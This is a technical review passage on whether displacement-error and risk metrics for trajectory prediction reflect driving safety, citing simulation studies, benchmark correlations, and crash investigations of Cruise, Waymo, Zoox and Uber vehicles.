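Xu and colleagues keep only scenes in which the ego vehicle could safely follow its recorded path. This guarantees that every scene is solvable, but excludes the classic missed collision, in which the ego vehicle continues as before and another car enters its path. A model fails in these scenes by leaving the safe path or by driving it at the wrong speed.

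UniAD still forecasts other vehicles as an intermediate step, so Xu and colleagues could look for the cause of a failure. In one scene, UniAD predicts that a car overtaking on the right will turn right, and does not yield to it. It probably makes this prediction because cars in the right-hand lane usually turned in the training data. In another scene, UniAD predicts that a car will go straight, but the car cuts in from the left. Both are recognisable as forecasting errors. In a model that makes no forecasts, the same plan could mean that the model failed to detect the car, misjudged where it was going, or predicted the conflict and did not respond.

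Scenes that made one model fail also made another fail in 45% to 85% of cases. This suggests shared weaknesses, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the unselected scenes cause a failure. Part of the overlap may therefore only mean that some scenes are hard for any model.

A paired test could measure the delay without access to the model's internals. It would simulate the left turn twice, changing only whether the waiting car sets off, and record when the two plans begin to differ. In the drive described above, the plan has to change within about half a second. The measured delay would combine the delays of perception, forecasting and planning, so it is enough to judge the car's safety but doesn't show which of the three to fix.

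Researchers have already run closed-loop tests on systems without a visible forecast. The camera-driven system in the 2018 highway experiment was an end-to-end network, and O'Kelly and colleagues could estimate its rate of dangerous events from the outcomes alone. On a test track, Liu and colleagues steered a dummy car across the path of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 at about 32 km/h. The Tesla stopped in all five left-turn cases. Even if those five cases were a random sample, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

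### What unrealistic traffic does to the results

Rempe and colleagues' rule-based system crashed in 3.2% of the unaltered scenes, even with the best settings for each scene, although no real collision had occurred in any of them. This was probably in part because the recorded cars couldn't make room for it.

Learned traffic reacts better, but it can also miss some behaviour because a traffic model is itself a predictor. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) observes that a predictor that keeps only the six most likely kinds of behaviour leaves out rare and dangerous ones. If the traffic model and the predictor under test learned from the same recordings, both may leave out drivers who pull out too late. The simulated drives will then go well because no such driver appears in them, but a real drive might go badly when one does.

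Small movements before a manoeuvre also affect how hard the test is. Real drivers may creep forward or turn their wheels before they set off. The test is too hard if simulated cars stand perfectly still and then go, because the predictor has less warning than it would on the road, and too easy if they always roll forward smoothly first.

Errors in the traffic model carry over directly into estimated crash rates. If one driver in 1,000 pulls out too late but only one in 10,000 does so in the model, the estimated rate of such crashes is ten times too low, and running more simulations only makes the wrong estimate more precise. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in Michigan's police-recorded crash data. This comparison covers only crashes among human drivers, so it doesn't show whether the model is accurate about how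 people behave around an automated car that brakes unexpectedly.

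## Do prediction-error scores tell how safely a system drives?

The same displacement error can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on its direction. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass another car, and the forecast leaves 0.6 metres between them. If the other car is actually 1.0 metre further away than forecast, the gap is 1.6 metres and they pass safely. If it is 1.0 metre closer, the two cars overlap by 0.4 metres, so they crash.

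Let g be the forecast gap and e the error, counted as positive when the other car is closer than forecast. The cars collide when

$$e>g$$

ADE does not depend on the sign of e or on the gap, so a predictor with a lower ADE can miss more collisions. If the forecast gap is always 0.6 metres, a predictor that is always wrong by 0.5 metres never misses a collision. A second predictor is wrong by 0.2 metres in 95% of cases and by 1.0 metre in the other 5%. Its average error is only 0.24 metres, but if half of its large errors are positive, it misses a collision in 2.5% of cases.

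Researchers also use the term "displacement error" both for the error in forecasting other road users' paths and for the distance between the ego vehicle's planned path and the one a human driver took in the same scene. A small error in the second sense means only that the system planned to drive much as the human did, not that it accurately predicted where other road users would go. The formulas are the same, and papers on one kind of error often cite results about the other.

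### Weighting errors by what they could cause

Ivanovic and Pavone proposed multiplying each road user's error by a weight that depends on how much the forecast matters to the ego vehicle's plan. They first learn a cost function from recorded driving. It is high for plans that come close to other vehicles, demand a lot of steering and braking, or end far from the goal. The gradient of this cost with respect to a forecast position measures how sensitive the plan is to that forecast. If s_a is this sensitivity for road user a, and there are A road users, the weighted error is

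$$\mathrm{PI\text{-}ADE}=\frac1A\sum_{a=1}^{A} f(s_a)\,\mathrm{ADE}_a,\qquad f(s_a)=1+\max(0,\;s_a-s_a^{\text{real}})$$

where s_a^real is the sensitivity for the path that the road user really took. In a toy simulation of two vehicles meeting head-on, one forecast had the other vehicle veering into the ego vehicle's path and another had it steering away. Both had the same ADE and FDE. The sensitivities were 0.90 and 0.21, and 0.57 for the real path, so the weights are 1.33 and 1. Ivanovic and Pavone report a 25% higher error for the first forecast, although these weights make it a third higher.

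This formula gives extra weight to false positives but usually not to missed collisions. If the forecast shows the car steering away but it actually veers in, s_a will normally be smaller than s_a^real, so the weight is 1 and the missed collision counts like any other error of its size. Computing the sensitivity at the car's real position instead of its forecast position would probably fix this. Ivanovic and Pavone offered the measure as a proof of concept and did not compare it with driving outcomes.

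Shridhar and colleagues score the two kinds of mistake separately. They lay out a fan of simple manoeuvres that the ego vehicle could carry out, which they call beelines, and check each one moment by moment. For every position on a manoeuvre they use four probabilities:

- w, that the ego vehicle gets there
- x, that no real road user has blocked the way before
- r, that a real road user is there
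- u, that the forecast leaves the manoeuvre free up to that moment

The sums run over all manoeuvres and moments:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{\sum w\,x\,r\,u}{\sum w\,x},\qquad \text{discomfort}=\frac{\sum w\,x\,(1-r)(1-u)}{\sum w\,x\,(1-r)}$$

Risk is the share of the reachable space that the forecast shows as free but a road user actually occupies. Discomfort is the share of the free space that the forecast wrongly shows as occupied.

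In a simple version of the left-turn example, the ego vehicle has one manoeuvre, driving straight on, and three equally likely moments. The target vehicle enters the lane at the second moment, but the forecast shows it waiting. The third moment is excluded because the target vehicle is blocking the way. One of the two remaining moments is occupied and was not forecast, so the risk is 1/2. If the forecast instead shows the target vehicle turning but it actually waits, the risk is zero and the discomfort is 2/3, because the ego vehicle would give up the second and third moments unnecessarily.

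Shridhar and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving division, tested the risk score on 99 difficult scenes recorded by human drivers. They impaired a predictor by cutting its forecasts short and ran the whole driving system in simulation. Eighteen scenes ended unsafely, and these involved 27 road users whom human labellers had marked as likely to interact with the vehicle. Four of the ten road users with the highest risk scores were among these 27, as were seven of the top twenty. Displacement error was markedly worse at identifying them.

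The forecast failed to predict that one pedestrian would step off the pavement into the street. Among pedestrians and cyclists, this person ranked 9th by risk but 120th by displacement error. The displacement error was low because someone who steps off the pavement ends up only a short distance from where they would have been if they had kept walking along it. A cyclist who rode off the road ranked 3rd by displacement error but 108th by risk.

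The test used one predictor with one artificial fault. It is good evidence that the risk score finds dangerous moments, but not that it would rank several ordinary predictors correctly. The grid cells were also half a metre wide, which is wider than the 0.4-metre overlap in the opening example.

A third proposal changes the criterion with the traffic situation. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, want accurate forecasts on a quiet highway, but at an intersection they want forecasts that cover everything a neighbouring driver might do. Their score is

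$$\text{score}=p_c\,D-(1-p_c)\,\mathrm{ADE},\qquad D=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\det\Sigma_n(t)}$$

A neural network estimates p_c, the probability that the scene is critical. D measures how widely the forecast positions are spread. Σ_n(t) is their covariance matrix at time t, and the square root of its determinant is proportional to the area of an ellipse drawn around them. D is large for a waiting car if it turns in some forecast futures and keeps waiting in others.

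D is weak because it doesn't compare the forecasts with anything real. Futures scattered at random across the pavement would raise it as much as plausible ones. D is also in square metres and ADE in metres, so switching to feet would change the balance between them. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places a vehicle could physically reach, which would remove the worst cases.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

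Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing without signs, and A goes first while B waits. A prediction model outputs two futures, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. If each car is scored separately, minADE is zero, because the first future matches A's path exactly and the second matches B's. But neither future describes what happened, and in the first the two cars collide.

Joint measures prevent this mixing. The Waymo Open benchmark introduced a version of minADE that has to pick one future for the whole scene:

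$$\mathrm{minADE}_{\text{joint}}=\min_{1\le k\le K}\;\frac{1}{A\,T}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_a^{k}(t)-y_a(t)\rVert$$

In the example, each future has one car wrong, so the joint error is above zero. A companion measure is the collision rate in Yao's sense, the share of futures in which any two forecast road users overlap:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{joint}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{t,\;a<b}\,c\big(\hat y_a^{k}(t),\,\hat y_b^{k}(t)\big)$$

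The collision rate here is 1/2. This measure tests whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. The future in which both cars wait is just as wrong, although it has no collision. A rate of zero can be a bad sign, because a predictor that never shows two road users colliding cannot forecast a real crash between them.

In the left turn, it matters which car goes first. Hugenholtz (2024), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, a master's thesis from Delft, determines this from the forecasts by taking the line from one car to the other and adding up the changes in its angle over time. The line rotates one way if the turning car crosses in front of the ego vehicle and the other way if it crosses behind, so the sign of the total gives the order, even when the forecast positions are some distance off.

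Hugenholtz applied this to four predictors on nuScenes, looking only at pairs of vehicles whose paths merge or cross. The forecasts improved as the encounter approached, but in some cases the predictors still predicted the wrong order just before it. The thesis also illustrates how two models can have similar final displacement errors even though only one gets the order right.

None of these measures directly counts the collisions that a predictor misses. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, introduced one that does. For N real collisions, with z_i(t) as the real path of the other car involved, it is

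$$\mathrm{MR}_{\text{coll}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\max_{k,\,t}\,c\big(\hat y_i^{k}(t),\,z_i(t)\big)\Big]$$

or the share of real collisions that none of the K futures shows. To have enough collisions, they put volunteers in a driving simulator where nearby cars suddenly braked or cut in. This produced 1,879 usable events, of which 717 ended in a collision. They argue that ordinary training data, which leave out such events, teach predictors to expect friendlier drivers than there are.

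MTR, a leading predictor at the time, missed 23.7% of the collisions when scored on its most likely prediction alone, and 10.3% when scored on all six predictions. A predictor that assumed constant velocity missed 32.0%. MTR had trained on events from the same experiment, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar kinds of crashes.

In the scenes that ended in a collision, MTR had lower displacement errors (minADE and minFDE) than HPNet, whether the crash came early or late. But HPNet missed slightly fewer collisions, 9.2% with six predicted futures. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as a warning against choosing a predictor by displacement error. The evidence is limited, because the published percentages suggest about 200 test cases, so the difference would be only two collisions.

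A miss rate means little unless false alarms are also counted. The new predictor in the same study missed 7.7% to 9.3% of collisions, depending on the version. About 79% of its predicted futures showed a collision in events that ended in one, compared with 28% in events that ended safely. A planner that braked for all of the latter would be impractical, although these events were all emergencies in which braking was often right anyway.

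### Forecasting errors compared with simulated driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether smaller errors in forecasting other road users make the ego vehicle drive better. They combined eight predictors, from constant velocity to large neural networks, with two planners and ran 50 simulated drives for each predictor in each experiment. They compared driving performance with static ADE, calculated on a fixed set of recordings from the same simulator, and dynamic ADE, calculated on the test drives themselves.

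The correlations below are rough values implied by the reported changes. A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1 with driving performance, because smaller errors should go with better driving.

| Error measure | Simple planner | Planner that allows for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ADE on recordings | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| minADE on recordings | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| ADE during the drives | −0.77 | −0.51 |

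With eight predictors, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 meets that threshold. The +0.65 doesn't show that worse forecasts improve driving. The table supports the claim that ADE on recordings is a poor guide more strongly than it supports using any other measure.

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the static and dynamic versions to the interaction with other drivers that recordings leave out. This is plausible, but bad driving may cause large prediction errors as well as result from them, because an ego vehicle that drives erratically makes the surrounding traffic harder to forecast. Dynamic ADE also has little practical advantage, since anyone who has run the simulated drives can count the dangerous moments directly.

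Tran and colleagues measure "driving performance" as the average of three scores, for safety, speed and comfort. The safety score measures near misses, as the share of time the ego vehicle was within 1 metre of another road user. They chose this distance because the better planner rarely crashed.

In the paper's real-time simulation with the better planner, the constant-velocity predictor gave the best driving performance of the eight tested, scoring 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its forecasts took a thousandth of a second. HiVT, a neural network that took 24 times as long, scored 0.616. When the planner had 30 times as much computing time, the two scored almost the same, at 0.761 and 0.753. The planner requests many forecasts while it compares possible actions, so a slow predictor leaves it time to compare only a few. An error score from a fixed dataset does not include this delay.

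Da and colleagues tested their scenario-driven score for forecasts of other road users on 9,059 driving scenarios from nuScenes. They used one planner with three predictors and calculated correlations across scenarios separately for each predictor. Lower average displacement error (ADE) was associated with worse overall driving, with correlations of −0.34 to −0.40 after they reversed the sign of ADE so that higher meant better. Their own score's correlations with overall driving were +0.18 to +0.27.

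The negative values probably arise because, in fast traffic, forecasts are off by more metres and the ego vehicle also makes better progress, which counts as good driving. A measure that fails to distinguish easy scenes from hard ones may also still show which of two predictors is better on the same scenes.

The new score's correlations with collisions alone were between −0.11 and −0.16. The sign is right, but even the strongest correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The spread measure D on its own had correlations with overall driving of −0.59, +0.61 and −0.59 for the three predictors. Because the sign changes from one predictor to the next, D would be risky to rely on, and how the neural network weights it matters a lot.

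### How close the ego vehicle's plan is to a human's

The next three studies score the ego vehicle's own plan. They are direct evidence on whether planning like a human means driving safely, but only indirect evidence on whether forecasting well does, because a plan can be bad even when every forecast behind it was right.

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three planners on 151 unusual scenes from a Waymo dataset. They had people compare each plan with the human driver's path and decide whether the plan added a threat.

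| Planner | ADE over 5 seconds | Plans without an added threat | Plans without an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 35% | 83% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 47% | 84% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 49% | 91% |

The planner closest to the human path added the most threats. With only three planners, though, the rankings by ADE and by threat score would be exactly opposite by chance one time in six. The ADE values are within 18 centimetres of each other, and the threat scores of VMA and RAP differ by about three scenes. But the difference between Poutine and the other two is large enough to take seriously.

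The 32 threat categories include more than collisions. Poor driving quality was by far the most common problem, affecting about 30% of the plans. Of Poutine's plans, 65% had an added threat of some kind, but only 17% had an added collision threat.

The labels also depend on judgement. Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project, and they agreed well with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The two outsiders were less consistent, as were two of the researchers until the team gave them more examples, so the researchers' agreement may partly reflect a shared definition they learned on the project. The team also left out scenes with an obviously uncertain future, which makes the labels more reliable but probably excludes many situations like the left turn.

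Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM is open-loop and tests a single four-second plan. Its overall score is

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the ego vehicle avoids collisions that are its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, and TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision. EP measures progress and C measures comfort. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. Eight models had complete results on both benchmarks.

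| Model | NAVSIM overall score | NAVSIM collision part | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 |

The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.45 for the collision part alone and 0.83 for progress alone. The overall score is evidently useful for finding models that do well on Bench2Drive, but the collision part contributes nothing to this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that multiplying only drivable-area compliance (DAC) and ego progress (EP), which leaves out collisions, also gives 0.90.

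The collision part may still be useful. Seven of the eight models score between 97.8 and 98.6 on it, so tiny differences decide their order. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.90 with one from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Removing SafeDrive alone raises the 0.45 to 0.67. The Driving Score also varies by about 5 points when the same model repeats the test, which could change the order of several neighbouring models in the table.

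The Driving Score measures progress as well as safety, so a collision measure should not correlate perfectly with it. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor for hitting another vehicle is 0.6, so a car that hits one vehicle but finishes its route scores 60, which is higher than the 50 given to a car that drives faultlessly but stops for good halfway.

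SafeDrive scores best on the collision part but ranks only fifth on Driving Score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the benchmark version used for these eight models reports slow driving separately from the Driving Score. Excessive caution may still have lowered the score, for example if the car got stuck and didn't complete its routes, but the comparison doesn't show this.

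Across seven models, the reported rank correlation between the plan's average distance from the human path and the Driving Score is −0.36, but the seven pairs in the published table give about −0.14. With so few models, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score. In 2024, a small network that received only the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes, without any information about other traffic.

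The third study, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), compares drives by one end-to-end model, VaVAM, in a simulator built from real recordings. The model's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives that it completed (2.0 metres).

Choosing the safer drives by displacement error would have picked the wrong ones, but this does not show that copying the human driver causes crashes. A completed drive lasts longer, so the car has more time to drift away from the recording or fall behind it. Collisions may also be more common in dense, slow traffic, where all distances are smaller. The result comes from one model, and the part of the test set that Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues used for this kind of analysis has only 34 scenes.

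Their main experiment is more convincing because it changes the plans and measures the effect. A short program kept the end of each plan fixed and smoothed the earlier points so that the car could follow them more easily. This changed the plans' average distance from the human path by 3 centimetres. On the 34 scenes, the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD, even though UniAD's plans had moved slightly further from the human path.

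Here too the closed-loop score combines safety with other qualities, and on the full set of 185 scenes the two often moved apart:

| Model | Closed-loop score, before and after smoothing | Collision part, before and after (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 18.1 → 31.0 | 52 → 54 |
| UniAD | 26.8 → 32.4 | 69 → 72 |
| LTF | 17.9 → 20.7 | 44 → 38 |
| VAD | 15.7 → 17.4 | 55 → 52 |
| DrivoR | 34.6 → 36.2 | 63 → 62 |

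The overall score rose for all five models, but its collision part fell for three of them. VaVAM's large gain came with a rise in its comfort score from 14 to 97. But in a second simulator, which has no comfort score, smoothing reduced the share of drives with an at-fault collision by 3 to 4 percentage points for the two models tested.

Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues also measured how often VaVAM's planned positions overlapped another road user. The share was 1.2% at the first point of the plan, 8.2% at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% at the end. FDE measures error only at the end, so it leaves out the part of the plan where most of the overlaps were.

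### What displacement error is still good for

Displacement error is most useful for comparing versions of the same model on the same scenes. Sun and colleagues found that, within one planner's results, plans further from the human path added more threats, but the relationship weakened when they compared different planners. Errors measured over five seconds were more informative than errors measured over three, because many mistakes only become visible once the car has entered the wrong lane or the path of another vehicle. Very large errors were the most reliable sign of danger.

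Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Waymo researchers from 2025. Within one family of models, the error on recordings and the failure rate in closed-loop simulation fell together in a regular way as the models grew, but this relationship did not hold for models with a different design. If a predictor's error doubles after retraining, that is therefore a reason to look for a fault, but an improvement of a few centimetres is no evidence that the car has become safer.

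It also matters which road users are included in the error score. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, including only those who might affect the ego vehicle's plan moved the correlation with driving performance by 0.17 to 0.20 in the right direction. For the left turn, one would measure the error for cars that may cross the ego vehicle's lane, at the last moment when braking still helps. Recording the error's sign and the forecast gap requires no additional data, and together they distinguish missed collisions from false alarms.

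Establishing how well any of these scores predicts collisions would take a much larger comparison. If the true correlation were 0.45, a study would need about 36 driving systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than four times as many as either Tran and colleagues or Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared. The study would also need enough simulated driving to measure each system's crash rate, and 50 drives with a good planner were not enough for that.

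## Recall reports and crash investigations that name a wrong forecast

Wrong forecasts have also contributed to crashes on real roads. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox described such crashes in recall reports between 2022 and 2025. Federal investigators found that an Uber test vehicle that hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018 had failed to predict her path.

Three of these cases are quite unlike the altered drives from the optimisation experiments. The other road user made no sudden or deceptive move, but the software misidentified it or wrongly predicted how its parts would move. In two more, the software gave too much weight to one of two plausible manoeuvres. Needless hard braking by Zoox vehicles, the opposite error, contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone.

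In the United States, a company that recalls driving software describes the fault in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. All three companies controlled their fleets and had updated the software before they filed, so no car had to go back to a workshop. Every vehicle with the faulty software counts as defective, so the number of vehicles in a recall reflects the size of the fleet, not how often the fault occurred.

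### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a joint. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software at first detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the car began to brake too late because the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.

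The car's sensors could still detect the rear section of the bus, which the car hit. A forecast based only on that section's measured speed would probably have shown the bus slowing down. The error came from combining that good measurement with an outdated assumption about the front section, which was out of sight.

Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, so its vehicles had been driving with it for about ten weeks. The company updated all 300 vehicles two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause.

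On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, and the pickup's rear wheels pointed to one side, so it travelled at an angle. The truck drove straight in the centre turn lane while the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup a few minutes later.

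Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion but leaves the cause-of-defect field blank. The company's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Neither document gives the path the software forecast. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the lane.

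In the simulated drives, a new forecast every fraction of a second often corrected an earlier error in time. Here the error persisted, probably because the pickup stayed at the same angle and each new forecast started from the same misleading information. The second car had the same weakness as the first. Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. Two collisions with one truck are consistent with that, but they suggest that a car was quite likely to crash when it met such a combination, although Waymo doesn't report how many of its cars passed the truck safely.

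Neither car had riders, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was injured. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions four days later, updated 444 vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February after several more discussions with the agency.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

The Uber crash is the best documented of these cases, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated it using the vehicle's recorded data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The SUV's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. This timeline follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle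 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Time before impact | Software's classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two forecasts above |
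| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, three design rules together kept the software from forecasting the collision. The software forecast an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving sideways.

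The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Correct classification might not have been enough, because the software had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It could forecast such a crossing only after detecting the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their speed.

If the software had kept her past positions and simply extended her motion, it would probably have forecast the collision several seconds ahead. But in the concealed collisions of the left-turn experiment, the past motion contained almost no sign of what would follow.

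The recorded speeds show that 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 48 metres away, it could have stopped by braking at a little over 4 m/s². Uber allowed its system to brake at up to 7 m/s². To stop in time at that rate, the SUV had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before the impact, even if its brakes reached full force instantly. At that moment, the software forecast that the object would stay still and planned to steer around it.

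The forecast did not show the pedestrian in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the software then held back emergency braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

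Removing the one-second delay would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the SUV would still have hit her at about 56 km/h if it had started braking at the moment of the correct forecast. If the full braking of 7 m/s² had been available at once, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

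The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the forecast, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company could have anticipated the situation. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In a later closed-course test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

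After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object was reclassified, and to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her.

### Too much confidence in one manoeuvre

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault in general terms. When a car creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, the software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane. The robotaxi plans its path accordingly and can't respond in time if the car stops instead.

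Zoox reported no injuries. It halted all driverless operation and, two days after the crash, concluded from simulations that the fault arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h). It then resumed operation on slower roads, identified the root cause a day later, and updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April. Zoox doesn't explain why the fault depended on speed, but stopping distance is a likely reason. Braking at 6 m/s², a car at 64 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, twice as far as the ego vehicle in the left-turn example at 46 km/h. At lower speeds, the car may still have room to stop after the next forecast corrects the error.

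The fault here is overconfidence, since nobody can be sure whether a creeping car will stop or keep going. If the forecast gives both possibilities a substantial probability, the planner can slow down until it is clear which is happening. minADE would not reveal the overconfidence as long as one of the forecast futures had the car stopping.

In Cruise's earlier crash, on 3 June 2022, the automated car was turning left. An oncoming car was approaching at about 64 km/h in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. The software forecast that the other car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car, which braked to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

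In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise defends the forecast by pointing out that the car was in a right-turn lane. The car's speed is a reason to doubt this defence. Ordinary tyres can grip at up to roughly 32 km/h around a corner with a radius of 10 metres, and slowing from 64 to 32 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 20 metres. If the car was less than 20 metres from the corner and wasn't braking, it was unlikely to turn right, but Cruise doesn't give the distance.

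One wrong forecast probably led to both kinds of error in this crash. It implied a collision if the Cruise car completed its turn, which may well have been a false positive, since a few more metres would have taken the rear of the car out of the way. It also implied no collision if the car stopped, which was a false negative. Classifying such a crash therefore requires comparing the forecast with the real path for both the manoeuvre the planner chose and the one it abandoned.

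Police named the speeding driver as the party most at fault in their report. Cruise nevertheless stopped making these left turns until it had updated its 80 vehicles on 6 July, and said the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. It reported only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless turns. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash in 4.9 million turns to one in 22,000.

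### Braking for collisions that were not coming

Zoox filed a recall for the opposite problem in March 2025, a month before the Las Vegas driveway crash. The recall followed two crashes in April 2024 of test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a vehicle braked needlessly hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. Zoox said the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision". The vehicle braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into it.

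Only the San Francisco crash clearly involves a wrong forecast. Claims Journal (2025) described the other fault as an overcautious reaction to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the light had turned green. The software may have wrongly forecast that the cyclist would cross the vehicle's path, or the forecast may have been correct and the planner may have required too much distance from the cyclist.

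When NHTSA closed the investigation it had opened in May 2024, it concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused an injury. The recall covered 258 vehicles, and according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), Zoox had updated the driverless ones by 7 November 2024. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect, because it considered such situations unlikely and their consequences minor.

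In the San Francisco case, braking would have been the wrong response even if the forecast had been right, because braking makes a vehicle more likely to be hit from behind. The planner needs the direction of a predicted impact as well as its probability.

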